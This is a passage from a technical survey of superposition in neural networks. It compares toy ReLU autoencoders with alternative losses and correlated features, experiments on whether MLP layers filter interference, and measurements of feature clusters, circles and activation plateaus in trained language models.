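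The fourth-power loss distinguishes between arrangements with the same squared interference because it penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. For four features in a plane, the square and the four lines 45 degrees apart have equal squared interference. With unit vectors, the fourth powers of the interference add up to 1 per feature for the square and ½ for the lines, so this loss favours the lines, while the ReLU model favours the square. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes how the fourth-power loss also changed the outcome in a dispute over compressed computation.

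Binary cross-entropy may fail beyond three features because the bias is missing. Without one, a read vector can only divide the plane along a line through the origin. With three arrows 120 degrees apart, such a line can separate any one arrow from the other two, but with four or more, no arrangement allows this for every arrow. With a bias, the line could sit away from the origin and cut off any single corner of a polygon.

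The softmax cross-entropy result matters most for the residual stream, because a language model's output layer uses the same loss. The result agrees with the theory of softmax codes, in which the output vectors also spread apart without a ReLU. Linda and Phil could test this loss only with one active feature, since it assumes a single correct answer.

All four losses reward the network for identifying features. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) instead trained the toy architecture to judge which of several points on a circle were most alike. When trained with the usual reconstruction loss, the network became better at identifying the points but no better at judging their similarity. Keeping features apart therefore helps reconstruction, but other tasks may reward placing similar features close together.

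### Features that correct one another

Assuming that features are independent simplifies the theory, but features in language are often correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than average to mention Christmas. *The Persian Rug* (2024), a mathematical study of the toy model, identifies correlated data as an open question.

The example of French, music and contract shows why correlations matter. Suppose that every text has exactly one of the three features, always at full strength, and that each of the three arrows has a squared length of ⅔. For a French text, the readings are ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. Adding a bias of ⅓ to each gives the exact strengths, 1, 0 and 0, without a ReLU. Two dimensions can hold all the information because exactly one feature is always present, so the third strength follows from the other two. More generally, Shi and colleagues state that if the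 features' covariance is singular, meaning that the strengths do not vary in every possible direction, a linear reader may be able to recover all the remaining variation.

Lucas Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London studied this effect in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their argument starts from the linear model with tied weights, where the reading x′ᵢ is ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ plus the interference from the other features. If all strengths are measured from their averages and εᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the error, rearranging gives

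interference on i = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ − εᵢ

If the data vary in at most d directions, the best linear model has no error, so εᵢ is zero. The interference then equals the part of the signal that the short write vector does not supply. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

In an idealized year, each month's strength follows a cosine wave that peaks in that month. Twelve write vectors around a circle, each with a squared length of ⅙, reproduce all 12 strengths exactly. When December is at its peak, its own term supplies one sixth of its reading and the other months supply the rest. Even June adds to the reading, because its below-average strength is multiplied by its negative overlap with December.

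The total squared length of the 12 vectors is 2, the number of dimensions. Any such linear solution in d dimensions has a total of d, while a network that relies on a ReLU to filter interference needs n vectors of length about 1, for a total of about n. This difference matters in training with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. The earlier linear model, with its equal, independent features, also allowed such short vectors, but the interference between its features did not make up for the missing signal.

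Weight decay can have a different effect when features are independent. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used it to control the degree of superposition in a ReLU toy model, where stronger decay led to less superposition. The two findings are compatible because a network can reduce its weights either by dropping some independent features or by letting correlated features share directions.

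Constructive interference relies on the usual pattern of the data. If a text is both French and about music, the three-arrow reader above gives ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓. Most real data vary a little in almost every direction, so some error remains even on typical inputs. The same network can also use a ReLU with a negative bias to remove part of this error.

### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues first compared a linear and a ReLU autoencoder on 12 features that stand for months. To create an input, they picked a point in the year and switched each month on or off independently, with months closer to that point more likely to be on. With the settings they list, about four features are active on average.

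The linear autoencoder arranged the features according to the circular pattern in the data, as did the ReLU autoencoder when d was below 6. From d = 6 to d = 10, the ReLU autoencoder instead arranged them in antipodal pairs. At d = 12, every feature had its own dimension and the circular arrangement no longer appeared.

The change at six dimensions probably occurs because six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features fit into perpendicular antipodal pairs, an arrangement with no positive overlap. Opposite months also suit this pairing because, under the listed settings, two months half a year apart are active together in fewer than 1% of inputs, so they rarely cancel. Below six dimensions, antipodal pairs cannot hold all the features without positive overlap, and an arrangement that uses the correlations between months probably works better.

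The result was similar for features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere. The linear and ReLU models had similar overlaps in two and three dimensions, but the overlaps diverged when d was larger. The ReLU model used its ReLU to form antipodal pairs only when it had enough dimensions.

### Ten thousand words

For more realistic data, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took its 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common function words, and treated each as an on-or-off feature. The training set has about 1.6 million inputs, each recording which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This setup gives natural correlations between features while keeping the true features known, which is impossible in a real language model.

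The network was the standard ReLU autoencoder with tied weights and squared error. With d = 200, words with related meanings had similar write vectors, and a two-dimensional map of the vectors showed clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. The clusters were weaker at d = 800 but reappeared with weight decay, as expected from the argument about vector lengths.

January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the principal components of the word data alone show the months in a circle. At d = 1,000, the leading principal components of the learned write vectors for the 12 months showed the same circle. Christmas and summer lay near the months in which they usually occur. December's interference helped to reconstruct Christmas. The contributions of all 12 months nearly cancelled when a text mentioned every month.

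To test whether recovering the month features required the ReLU, the researchers trained a linear decoder on the network's hidden vectors. The decoder explained 98% of the variance in the month features, although no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others. The circular arrangement of the months is therefore compatible with linear decoding.

The network that produced the circle still had an output ReLU for every word. Changing the data was enough to produce clusters and circles. Circular features in language models are therefore not enough on their own to show that the output ReLU makes the toy model unrealistic, because the mismatch could just as plausibly come from the toy model's use of independent features.

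Clusters are also weak evidence that a network stores individual features well. Words for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance still clustered by meaning. A network can place a rare medical term among other medical terms because they share a context, even if it can't distinguish between them.

### When context helps a reading

Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help the network reconstruct a word. They compared the network's reconstruction of each word in isolation with its reconstruction in real inputs, where other words are also present. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members, the network explained more than half of the variance in real inputs but almost none when each word appeared alone. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples that contained it.

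The ReLU was still important. Related words raise the reading for "Beatles" even when the word is absent, and a negative bias keeps this false reading below zero, so the ReLU outputs 0. In a simplified example, two words share a write vector of length 1 and each has a bias of −1. If both words are present, each reading is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and if only one is present, both readings are 1 − 1 = 0. The network avoids a false reading for the absent word but misses the present one because it appears in an unusual context, without the other word.

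"Christmas" was a milder case, with a reading of 0.2 in isolation instead of the correct 1. Context again helped in 81% of samples. Other weather terms improved the reading for "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation sample that contained the word.

To see how many words needed the ReLU in a network with 800 dimensions, the researchers checked whether a linear decoder explained at least half of each word's variance. It did for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear decoder, and the other 5,405 presumably reached it with neither decoder.

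These numbers depend heavily on the choice of threshold. A linear decoder explains exactly half of the variance of a feature in an independent antipodal pair, so a typical example of nonlinear superposition lies on the boundary. The 522 words are also fewer than the 800 dimensions, so some of them may pass because they have a dimension almost to themselves rather than because of constructive interference.

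Detecting the 4,073 words may not require a nonlinear reader either. Explained variance is a strict measure for rare features. If a word occurs in one of every 1,000 inputs and the interference has a standard deviation of 0.07, as in the earlier example with 20 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the best linear reading explains only about 17% of the variance. Small errors on the 999 inputs without the word outweigh the signal. Yet the reading is near 1 when the word is present and near 0 when it is absent, so a threshold halfway between would almost never be wrong. The linear test measures how well a decoder reconstructs a word's strength, but a later layer may only depend on whether the word is present.

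The split between the groups also changes with the data. When each input covered more text, a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU autoencoder's output. More words were active at once, but their strengths varied along fewer main directions. Word frequency had a similar effect. As d grew, the network moved the months to nearly perpendicular directions first, while the less frequent Roman numerals kept their ordered pattern longer.

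### Circles that come from the task

Some circles don't come from correlations between features. Networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, arrange the numbers in circles even when all pairs of numbers are equally common. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity. A network that stores the sine and cosine of an angle produces a circle because points with those coordinates lie on one. The circle needs only two features in two dimensions, so it doesn't involve superposition.

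They demonstrated the difference with a small network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, for example that Seattle lies north-west of Denver. A linear readout of the learned city vectors predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded coordinates reduced accuracy on the task from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

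A circular arrangement of month representations in a language model could therefore come from words that occur together, from calculations with dates, or from both, and the shape alone does not show which. Neither explanation depends on an output ReLU.

### Features that never occur together

Correlations can also make the ReLU more useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) divided 200 features into two sets of 100. Each input had two active features, both from the same set. The trained network had some very large negative overlaps between the sets, while the overlaps within each set varied less.

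With a ReLU, such overlaps cause almost no error. When a feature in the first set is active, the ReLU removes its negative interference with the second set, and no feature in the second set is active for that interference to distort. With linear reads, the same overlaps would produce large false readings, though a suitable bias or a later nonlinearity might correct some of them. This arrangement is therefore more likely than the circle of months to depend on the output ReLU.

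The same note includes a toy model with separate write and read matrices:

h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The model is trained to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a fixed matrix that connects each input feature to several outputs. Olah and colleagues trained two networks, each with 128 features in 16 dimensions, from different random starts and compared the effective connections between features. Some connections serve the task, while others are interference from squeezing the features into 16 dimensions. The two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring the small connections would not separate them. The model relaxes the assumption of tied weights but keeps the ReLU, and the experiment does not test how well a linear reader would perform. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

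The number of training examples can also change the geometry. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes ReLU-output networks with d = 2 trained on finite datasets with many sparse features. The write vectors often looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the individual training examples formed clean patterns. So even with the ReLU and squared error unchanged, the familiar polygons of features depend on having enough data.

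### A small transformer with normalization

The toy experiment closest to a real residual stream is in the appendix of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer with a 768-dimensional stream on WikiText-103 to report, at each position, which of 16,000 words had already appeared in the text. The model applied normalization before attention, before the MLP and after the MLP. The output layer reused the word embeddings as its read vectors and had no ReLU. The loss was binary cross-entropy, applied to each word separately.

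The model again developed clusters of related words and an ordered circle of months. The output ReLU is therefore unnecessary for this geometry, and normalization does not prevent it. The experiment had no matching model without normalization, so it cannot show what normalization contributes.

Binary cross-entropy barely penalizes a strongly negative score for an absent word, so negative interference remains harmless for absent words, as it is with a ReLU. Positive scores do less harm with a language model's softmax. Predicting the next word is also a different task from remembering all the previous ones.

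None of these toy models has all of normalization, separate read and write vectors, a softmax loss and correlated features. Linda and Phil used separate vectors and a softmax, but no normalization and only one active feature. The small transformer had normalization and natural text, but tied its input and output vectors and made a separate prediction for each word. Prieto and colleagues leave models with untied weights to future work. Toy models cannot show how much each of these choices affects the geometry of a residual stream until someone varies them within one design.

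| Assumption changed | Geometry found | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Output function | Antipodal pairs with GELU and SiLU; almost no superposition with tanh | Antipodal pairs depend on removing negative readings, and not every nonlinearity does this |
| No ReLU, and a loss on the target feature only | 100 directions in a plane, 31 of which identify their feature | A linear model can store many features if false readings hardly count |
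| No ReLU, untied weights, softmax loss | Features clearly separated, with one active at a time | A loss that compares scores can favour superposition without a ReLU |
| Cyclic correlations, ReLU kept | Circle below six dimensions, antipodal pairs from six to ten | The data and the width affect whether the network uses the ReLU to form pairs |
| Natural word correlations, ReLU kept | Clusters of related words and a circle of months | Geometry like that of language models can arise with the output ReLU in place |
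| Two sets of features that never occur together, ReLU kept | Very large negative overlaps between the sets | Some correlations make the ReLU more useful |
| Transformer with normalization and binary cross-entropy | Clusters of related words and a circle of months | This geometry does not need an output ReLU, but the effect of normalization remains unknown |

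## Experiments on whether the next MLP layer filters interference

The residual stream has no ReLU, but the toy model can be defended by arguing that its ReLU stands for the MLP that reads the stream. If MLP neurons remove interference as they read, the toy model has the right filter but applies it one step too early. Elhage and colleagues base their case for the output ReLU on this idea, and researchers have tested parts of it in small networks and in trained language models.

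### What the defence requires

An MLP layer may have too few neurons to filter each feature separately. With d = 4,096, a layer typically has 16,384 neurons. If the residual stream holds a million features and each neuron detects one, a layer can cover only 1.6% of them. That may be enough if each layer uses few features. Otherwise, groups of neurons have to filter out the interference jointly, with each neuron helping to detect many features.

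Interference can also return when the MLP writes the cleaned values back to the stream, because the MLP adds its output without erasing what is already there. In the three-arrow example, a French text gives readings of 1, −½ and −½, which three neurons with ReLUs turn into 1, 0 and 0. If the MLP then writes the clean French value back along the French arrow, the stream contains twice that arrow, and the next layer reads 2, −1 and −1. The interference is as large relative to the signal as before. It comes from the overlap between the arrows, so it returns whenever a layer writes a feature along them.

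Cleaning can still help an MLP compute new features from the clean values within the same layer, and it can reduce errors that earlier layers have added. If the stream is Wx + e, where e is the error, writing the cleaned features on top gives 2Wx + e. After normalization, the error is half as large relative to the signal. The defence is therefore most plausible for what an MLP computes with its own neurons. The overlaps are present again when an attention head later reads the stream.

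### Computing in superposition

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of superposition that earlier work had often treated together. Representational superposition stores more features than there are dimensions, as the toy model does in h. Computational superposition computes more new features than a layer has neurons. The distinction matters because neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not.

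Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers on a few neurons at a time from seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, detecting a phrase such as "social security" required combining neurons that each responded to many unrelated word sequences. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed to be dedicated to one property, such as whether a text is Python code. However, the information a classifier can extract from neurons may differ from what the model's later layers use. Gurnee and colleagues also warned that their methods could not prove that a neuron responds to only one feature.

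In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how groups of neurons could filter interference. They point out that the toy model's error only has to be small on average. For computation, they require what Garg and colleagues later called linear accessibility to hold on every input.

Their main example is a layer that computes, for every pair of on-or-off features, whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, with output

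ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For 1,000 features, this takes about 500,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and keep the bias of −1, so the neuron activates when at least two features in its subset are active. A later layer computes whether a text is both French and about music by averaging the neurons connected to both features. If the text is also a contract, the neurons connected to all three features output 2 instead of 1, but there are few of them, so the average barely changes. The thresholds and the averaging together filter the interference, and no single neuron detects French, music or the pair.

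Errors can still build up over many layers, in the worst case exponentially, because each layer passes its interference to the next. An error of 0.01 that doubled at every layer would exceed 1 after seven layers. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which returns the same features with much less interference. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this works for up to about d^1.5 features, or roughly 260,000 for d = 4,096. A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can compute many consecutive steps and be correct on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

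This proves that shared neurons can, in principle, remove interference from features. The proof covers on-or-off features in very large networks, and it does not show that training finds such layers. It also uses plain MLPs, in which each layer's output replaces its input. In a transformer, the layer's input stays in the residual stream, so a correction layer would have to cancel the interference or outweigh it.

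### A hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a small trained network that seemed to compute in superposition. It has 100 inputs, which are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W writes them into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Fifty ReLU neurons read the stream and add their output to it, and the transpose Wᵀ reads out the result. The network must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every input. Since the stream already carries xᵢ, the neurons appear to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

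A network that doesn't share neurons can compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its expected squared error is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6

The loss averaged over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation in the residual path. A hundred random directions are not exactly perpendicular, even in 1,000 dimensions. The final read of the stream therefore gives WᵀWx, which is x plus interference. To reach the target, the neurons have to supply

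ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − WᵀW

The term Mx is the stream's interference with its sign reversed, so the task unintentionally required the neurons to cancel interference as well as compute ReLUs.

To find out which part of the task produced the low loss, Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent MLP without a stream and varied M. The MLP reproduced the earlier results with the original M, but when M was set to zero, its loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. When they filled M with random numbers, the loss fell as the standard deviation of those numbers increased to about 0.03, then rose again at much larger values.

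Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss went straight back to the level of the simple solution, so the interference had not merely helped training to find a good solution that would then work without it.

The weights suggest where the gain came from. The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. For positive inputs, the neurons have to supply (I + M)x, which is longer than x in some directions and shorter in others. Fifty neurons can cover the longer directions and leave out the shorter ones, which probably gives a lower loss than leaving out half of 100 equal features. This explains only part of the gain. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that also beat the simple solution, but the trained network did better still.

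In one sense, the network is the kind of example that would support the defence, since its MLP responds to interference in the stream. But the neurons did this for whole directions that mix many features, rather than cleaning each feature separately. Separate read vectors could also have removed all of the interference, since there were only 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, but the design forced the read and write vectors to be equal.

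### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x) alone. On average, two of the 100 features were active. With squared error, the network's 50 neurons still computed half the functions and ignored the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error instead led the network to compute all 100 about equally well.

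One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but with fourth powers the single large error counts a hundred times as much as the small ones combined. Ignoring half the features then greatly increases the loss, and sharing neurons becomes the better choice. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution as 4.

| Measure | Squared error | Exponents from 2.5 to 8 |
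|---|---|---|
| Features computed well | About half | All 100 |
| Spread of error across features (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.999 | 0.028 to 0.046 |

In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature activates its own group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve groups. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its group and slightly negative for the others, so the ReLU sets the others to zero when only that feature is active. To test whether the groups identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values from one feature's group to another feature's group of the same size. The highest output was then always the one for the second feature.

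This is good evidence that training can produce the kind of shared filter that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand. A reconstruction that used the trained groups and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 13% higher than the trained network's. The best solution that doesn't share neurons had a loss about 26 times as high. The filter is imperfect because the groups overlap, which lets an active feature leak into the outputs of absent ones. The network limits this error by shrinking all its outputs, so an active feature comes out at about 81% of its correct strength.

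In the main version of this experiment, every feature has its own axis, so the input has no interference to remove. Two variants more closely resemble a residual stream with more features than dimensions. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the spread of errors rose to 0.20, which still suggests sharing but less clearly. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the spread was 0.06. The researchers checked only the spread in these variants and did not look for the groups of neurons.

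Whether an architecture appears capable of shared filtering can therefore depend on the loss. A failure under squared error is weak evidence about language models, which train on cross-entropy, and a success under a fourth-power loss may not transfer to them either. The residual path can also supply part of the answer or change the task, so an experiment has to separate the path's contribution before attributing the result to the neurons. Removing the path solves that problem but makes the network less like a transformer.

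### Plateaus in trained transformers

A language model's features are unknown, so researchers can't check directly whether an MLP has removed interference from them. Instead, they disturb the residual stream at an early layer and measure how much the later layers or the output change. If the model corrects small errors, a small disturbance should have almost no effect, and a graph of the effect against the size of the disturbance should start with a flat stretch, called an activation plateau.

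In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim ran the smallest GPT-2 model on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the residual stream vector at the last token toward random directions, keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed as soon as the rotation began.

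Heimersheim suggests that perhaps 100 of about 20,000 features are active in a real vector, and that a random disturbance adds a little to many of the absent ones. Each addition stays below a threshold and has no effect, as expected if the model filters interference. But part of the result can be explained without a filter, because a vector rotated by 40 degrees keeps 77% of its length along the original direction, so the active features lose less than a quarter of their strength. That alone cannot explain the difference between real and artificial starting points, but Heimersheim himself offered a deflationary reading of that difference: "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

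Stefan Heimersheim also found that rotating toward another real vector changed the output sooner than rotating in a random direction, which is expected if real vectors concentrate the disturbance in fewer features. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, later introduced a better baseline for random directions, and Heimersheim added a note to his report that baseline effects may explain most of the difference.

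Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replicated the plateaus more widely in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they moved the stream vector from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps. The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to that of the second. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly, so training produces the effect.

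The flat areas, which Janiak and colleagues call stable regions, appear to be large. A path between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of neuron gates changed sign along it. A filter with the same threshold for every feature would produce such a jump, since all the features of the second prompt would pass the threshold together. But the experiment doesn't distinguish this filter from a model that settles on one of two predictions and suppresses everything that doesn't fit, which would also produce such a jump.

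In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the part of the model that creates the plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus developed gradually, becoming flatter with each layer. When they repeated the test with the attention outputs held constant, little changed, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely. The curves were almost the same in the version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues had retrained to work without LayerNorm.

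This is the best evidence for the defence from a trained transformer. The effect occurs in the MLP layers, where the filter should be if the defence is right, and it doesn't require normalization. But the test disturbs the vector with a step toward another prompt and measures how far the whole vector moves, so it doesn't show whether the MLPs remove interference from individual features.

A test with artificial combinations of features, however, gave evidence against a filter that works on each feature separately. Such a filter should produce a plateau around any ordinary combination of a few active features. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built such combinations from the directions of a sparse autoencoder. They disturbed the artificial vectors, real vectors and random vectors 1,000 times each, and recorded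 how large a disturbance it took to move the last layer's vector by a fixed distance. The artificial vectors did not have plateaus like those of real vectors, even when they matched the real ones in number of features and the similarities between them. Either the filter depends on more than individual features, or the autoencoder's directions are not the ones the model uses.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports tests of whether later layers return the residual stream vector to its normal path after it has been moved to an unusual position. The response depended on the layer and the new position, and the paper raises error correction only as a possibility.

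### Single features and mixtures

A filter for interference should be more sensitive to real features than to arbitrary directions, because otherwise it would suppress both signal and noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing two candidate features with mixtures of them. They rotated the residual stream vector at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and recorded how far it had to move before the response at the second-to-last layer passed a threshold.

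Let u and v be the distances moved along the two directions, each divided by the distance that breaks the plateau when the model moves in that direction alone. The researchers fitted the boundary of the plateau with the curve

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If only the overall size of the disturbance matters, p is 2. If each feature has an independent threshold, the boundary approaches a square and p becomes very large. A mixture of two features then has to go farther than either feature alone to reach the boundary, because it puts only part of the disturbance into each.

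The candidate features came from several sources. Contrastive directions are average differences between paired texts, such as sentences with "he" and the same sentences with "she". MELBO directions come from a search for directions that have a large effect on later layers. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted curve and shows how much farther an equal mixture of two directions has to go than either direction alone.

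| Pairs of directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra distance for an equal mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | −0.5% |

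The candidate features differ consistently from the controls. The strictest control uses differences between random texts, which are built like contrastive directions but share no concept. The mean for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models and with different layers, texts and measures. This test found plateaus in a Gemma model, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma models as an exception to their stable regions. The two experiments differ in design.

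The effect is small, however. Fully independent thresholds would make an equal mixture go 41% farther, and the best candidates reach about 5%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that this understates the effect, because their candidates only approximate the model's features. They checked the argument on a hand-built network with known features, where p was between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave a p of only 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. The network filters strongly by design, because its activation function, the cube of tanh, almost eliminates small inputs. The test therefore shows that a filter would produce this effect and that imprecise directions would weaken it, but not that language models have such a filter.

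The results are relevant to superposition because, with p = 2, the response depends on at most d independent directions, so it cannot favour a much larger number of features over their mixtures. A value above 2 removes that limit, but several mechanisms could produce such a value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus may reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or that later layers may push unusual vectors back toward the region where normal ones lie, without treating features as fixed directions. They also searched for directions with a high p, but in preliminary tests some of the directions they found did not behave like features.

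All these tests measure the response to a disturbance added from outside, whereas the interference in the toy model is already present in every undisturbed vector. Plateaus show that trained transformers tolerate many small extra readings, largely because of their MLP layers, and the last experiment also shows a slight preference for directions that resemble features. A direct test of filtering would trace the false reading of one absent feature into an MLP and check whether the neurons that use that feature respond to it.

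## Measurements on trained language models

Researchers can compare the toy model's predictions about the relative directions of features with vectors in trained language models. When features are independent and equally important, training the ReLU toy model pushes similar write vectors apart, and which features become neighbours is random. In language models, related features lie close together, sometimes in a meaningful order. Overlaps do shrink as models get wider, as the toy model predicts, but this prediction depends very little on the ReLU. The measurements come from MLP activations, the residual stream and the output layer, so not all of them are evidence about the residual stream.

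### Clusters of related features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and detailed report of clustering. The paper studies MLP activations, not the residual stream. It uses SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons.

The smallest SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Related features had directions separated by small angles, and a two-dimensional map showed tight clusters for base64, Arabic script and many other contexts.

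Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features have similar causes and effects. For example, several features might respond to full stops in slightly different contexts, but all of them should make a space and a capital letter more likely. The model can produce this shared effect by giving the features similar patterns of neuron activations. Elhage and colleagues had tested toy features that tend to be active together, but those features had no shared effect on a later prediction. Bricken and colleagues conclude that superposition is denser and more structured in real models than in the toy models.

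These clusters are good evidence against a toy model with independent features, but not against its output ReLU, because the ReLU autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on natural word correlations also formed clusters. Antipodal pairs are also much less likely in these activations than in the residual stream, whatever the toy model predicts. The output of a ReLU neuron is never negative, so two features that are each active alone cannot move the activations away from zero in opposite directions.

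Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and many neurons still responded this way. This weakens an older argument for the toy model, in which Elhage and colleagues pointed to such neurons as a sign of superposition.

They explain this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two features in one neuron therefore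 lowers the cross-entropy loss, even without superposition. Under squared error, which the toy model uses, mixing may bring no advantage.

### Days and months in order

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in the residual stream. For GPT-2 Small, they grouped the features of a layer 7 sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by the cosine similarity of their directions. They rebuilt the activation vectors using only the features in one cluster and plotted the result along its top principal components. The days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

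Similar directions for Monday and Thursday are expected, since both are days. The order of the days around the circle is more informative, because nothing in a toy model with independent features would favor placing Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. The circle is much clearer in the reconstructed activations than in the SAE's directions alone. Single SAE features often respond to several days with different strengths, so the circle depends on how strongly the features are active as well as on their directions.

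Such clear shapes seem uncommon. Engels and colleagues also examined about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, a larger model, and only the clusters for days of the week and months of the year looked clearly interesting. Other clusters may have had structure that two-dimensional plots don't reveal. Circles are also easy to notice because researchers already knew them from networks that learn modular addition.

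The search also grouped features that point in similar directions, so it would not have put the two halves of an antipodal pair, or the three corners of a triangle, in the same cluster. The absence of the toy model's shapes from these plots is therefore not evidence that language models lack them.

### Whether a feature's position matters

The clusters and circles support the argument that superposition is an incomplete description of activation space. Suppose someone had a perfect list of a model's features, knew when each was active, and built a copy of the activation space by giving each feature a random direction nearly perpendicular to the others. If superposition were a complete description, the copy would be as useful to a later layer as the original. But the copy would lack the clusters and the circle of days, which a later layer may depend on.

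Position could help a model calculate with the days of the week. If the days lie evenly on a circle, a layer can turn each day into the next by rotating two dimensions by a seventh of a full turn. If the seven days instead have directions at right angles, a linear map can still do this, but it has to act on seven dimensions, which takes more computation. The plots alone don't establish that a model uses the circle in this way.

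The overlaps between all pairs of features determine the whole arrangement, apart from a rotation of the space, so a list of features and a table of their overlaps are enough to rebuild the clusters and circles. But the table only records the arrangement. An explanation has to derive the overlaps from something simpler. Prieto and colleagues do this for the months of the year, deriving their circle from how often words occur together.

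The argument refutes a stronger version of the superposition hypothesis, in which only the total interference on a feature matters and not which other features cause it. That version holds in the simplest toy model, where swapping two features leaves the loss unchanged. It does not hold in a language model that gives Monday and Tuesday similar representations.

### Signs in the residual stream

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, compared the residual streams of trained transformers with the toy model's h, looking only at the sign of each coordinate. In four language models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, they replaced every coordinate of the final stream vector with its sign, +1 or −1. The models kept 56 to 94% of their accuracy, measured by whether the right token was among the top five predictions. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced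 accuracy to zero.

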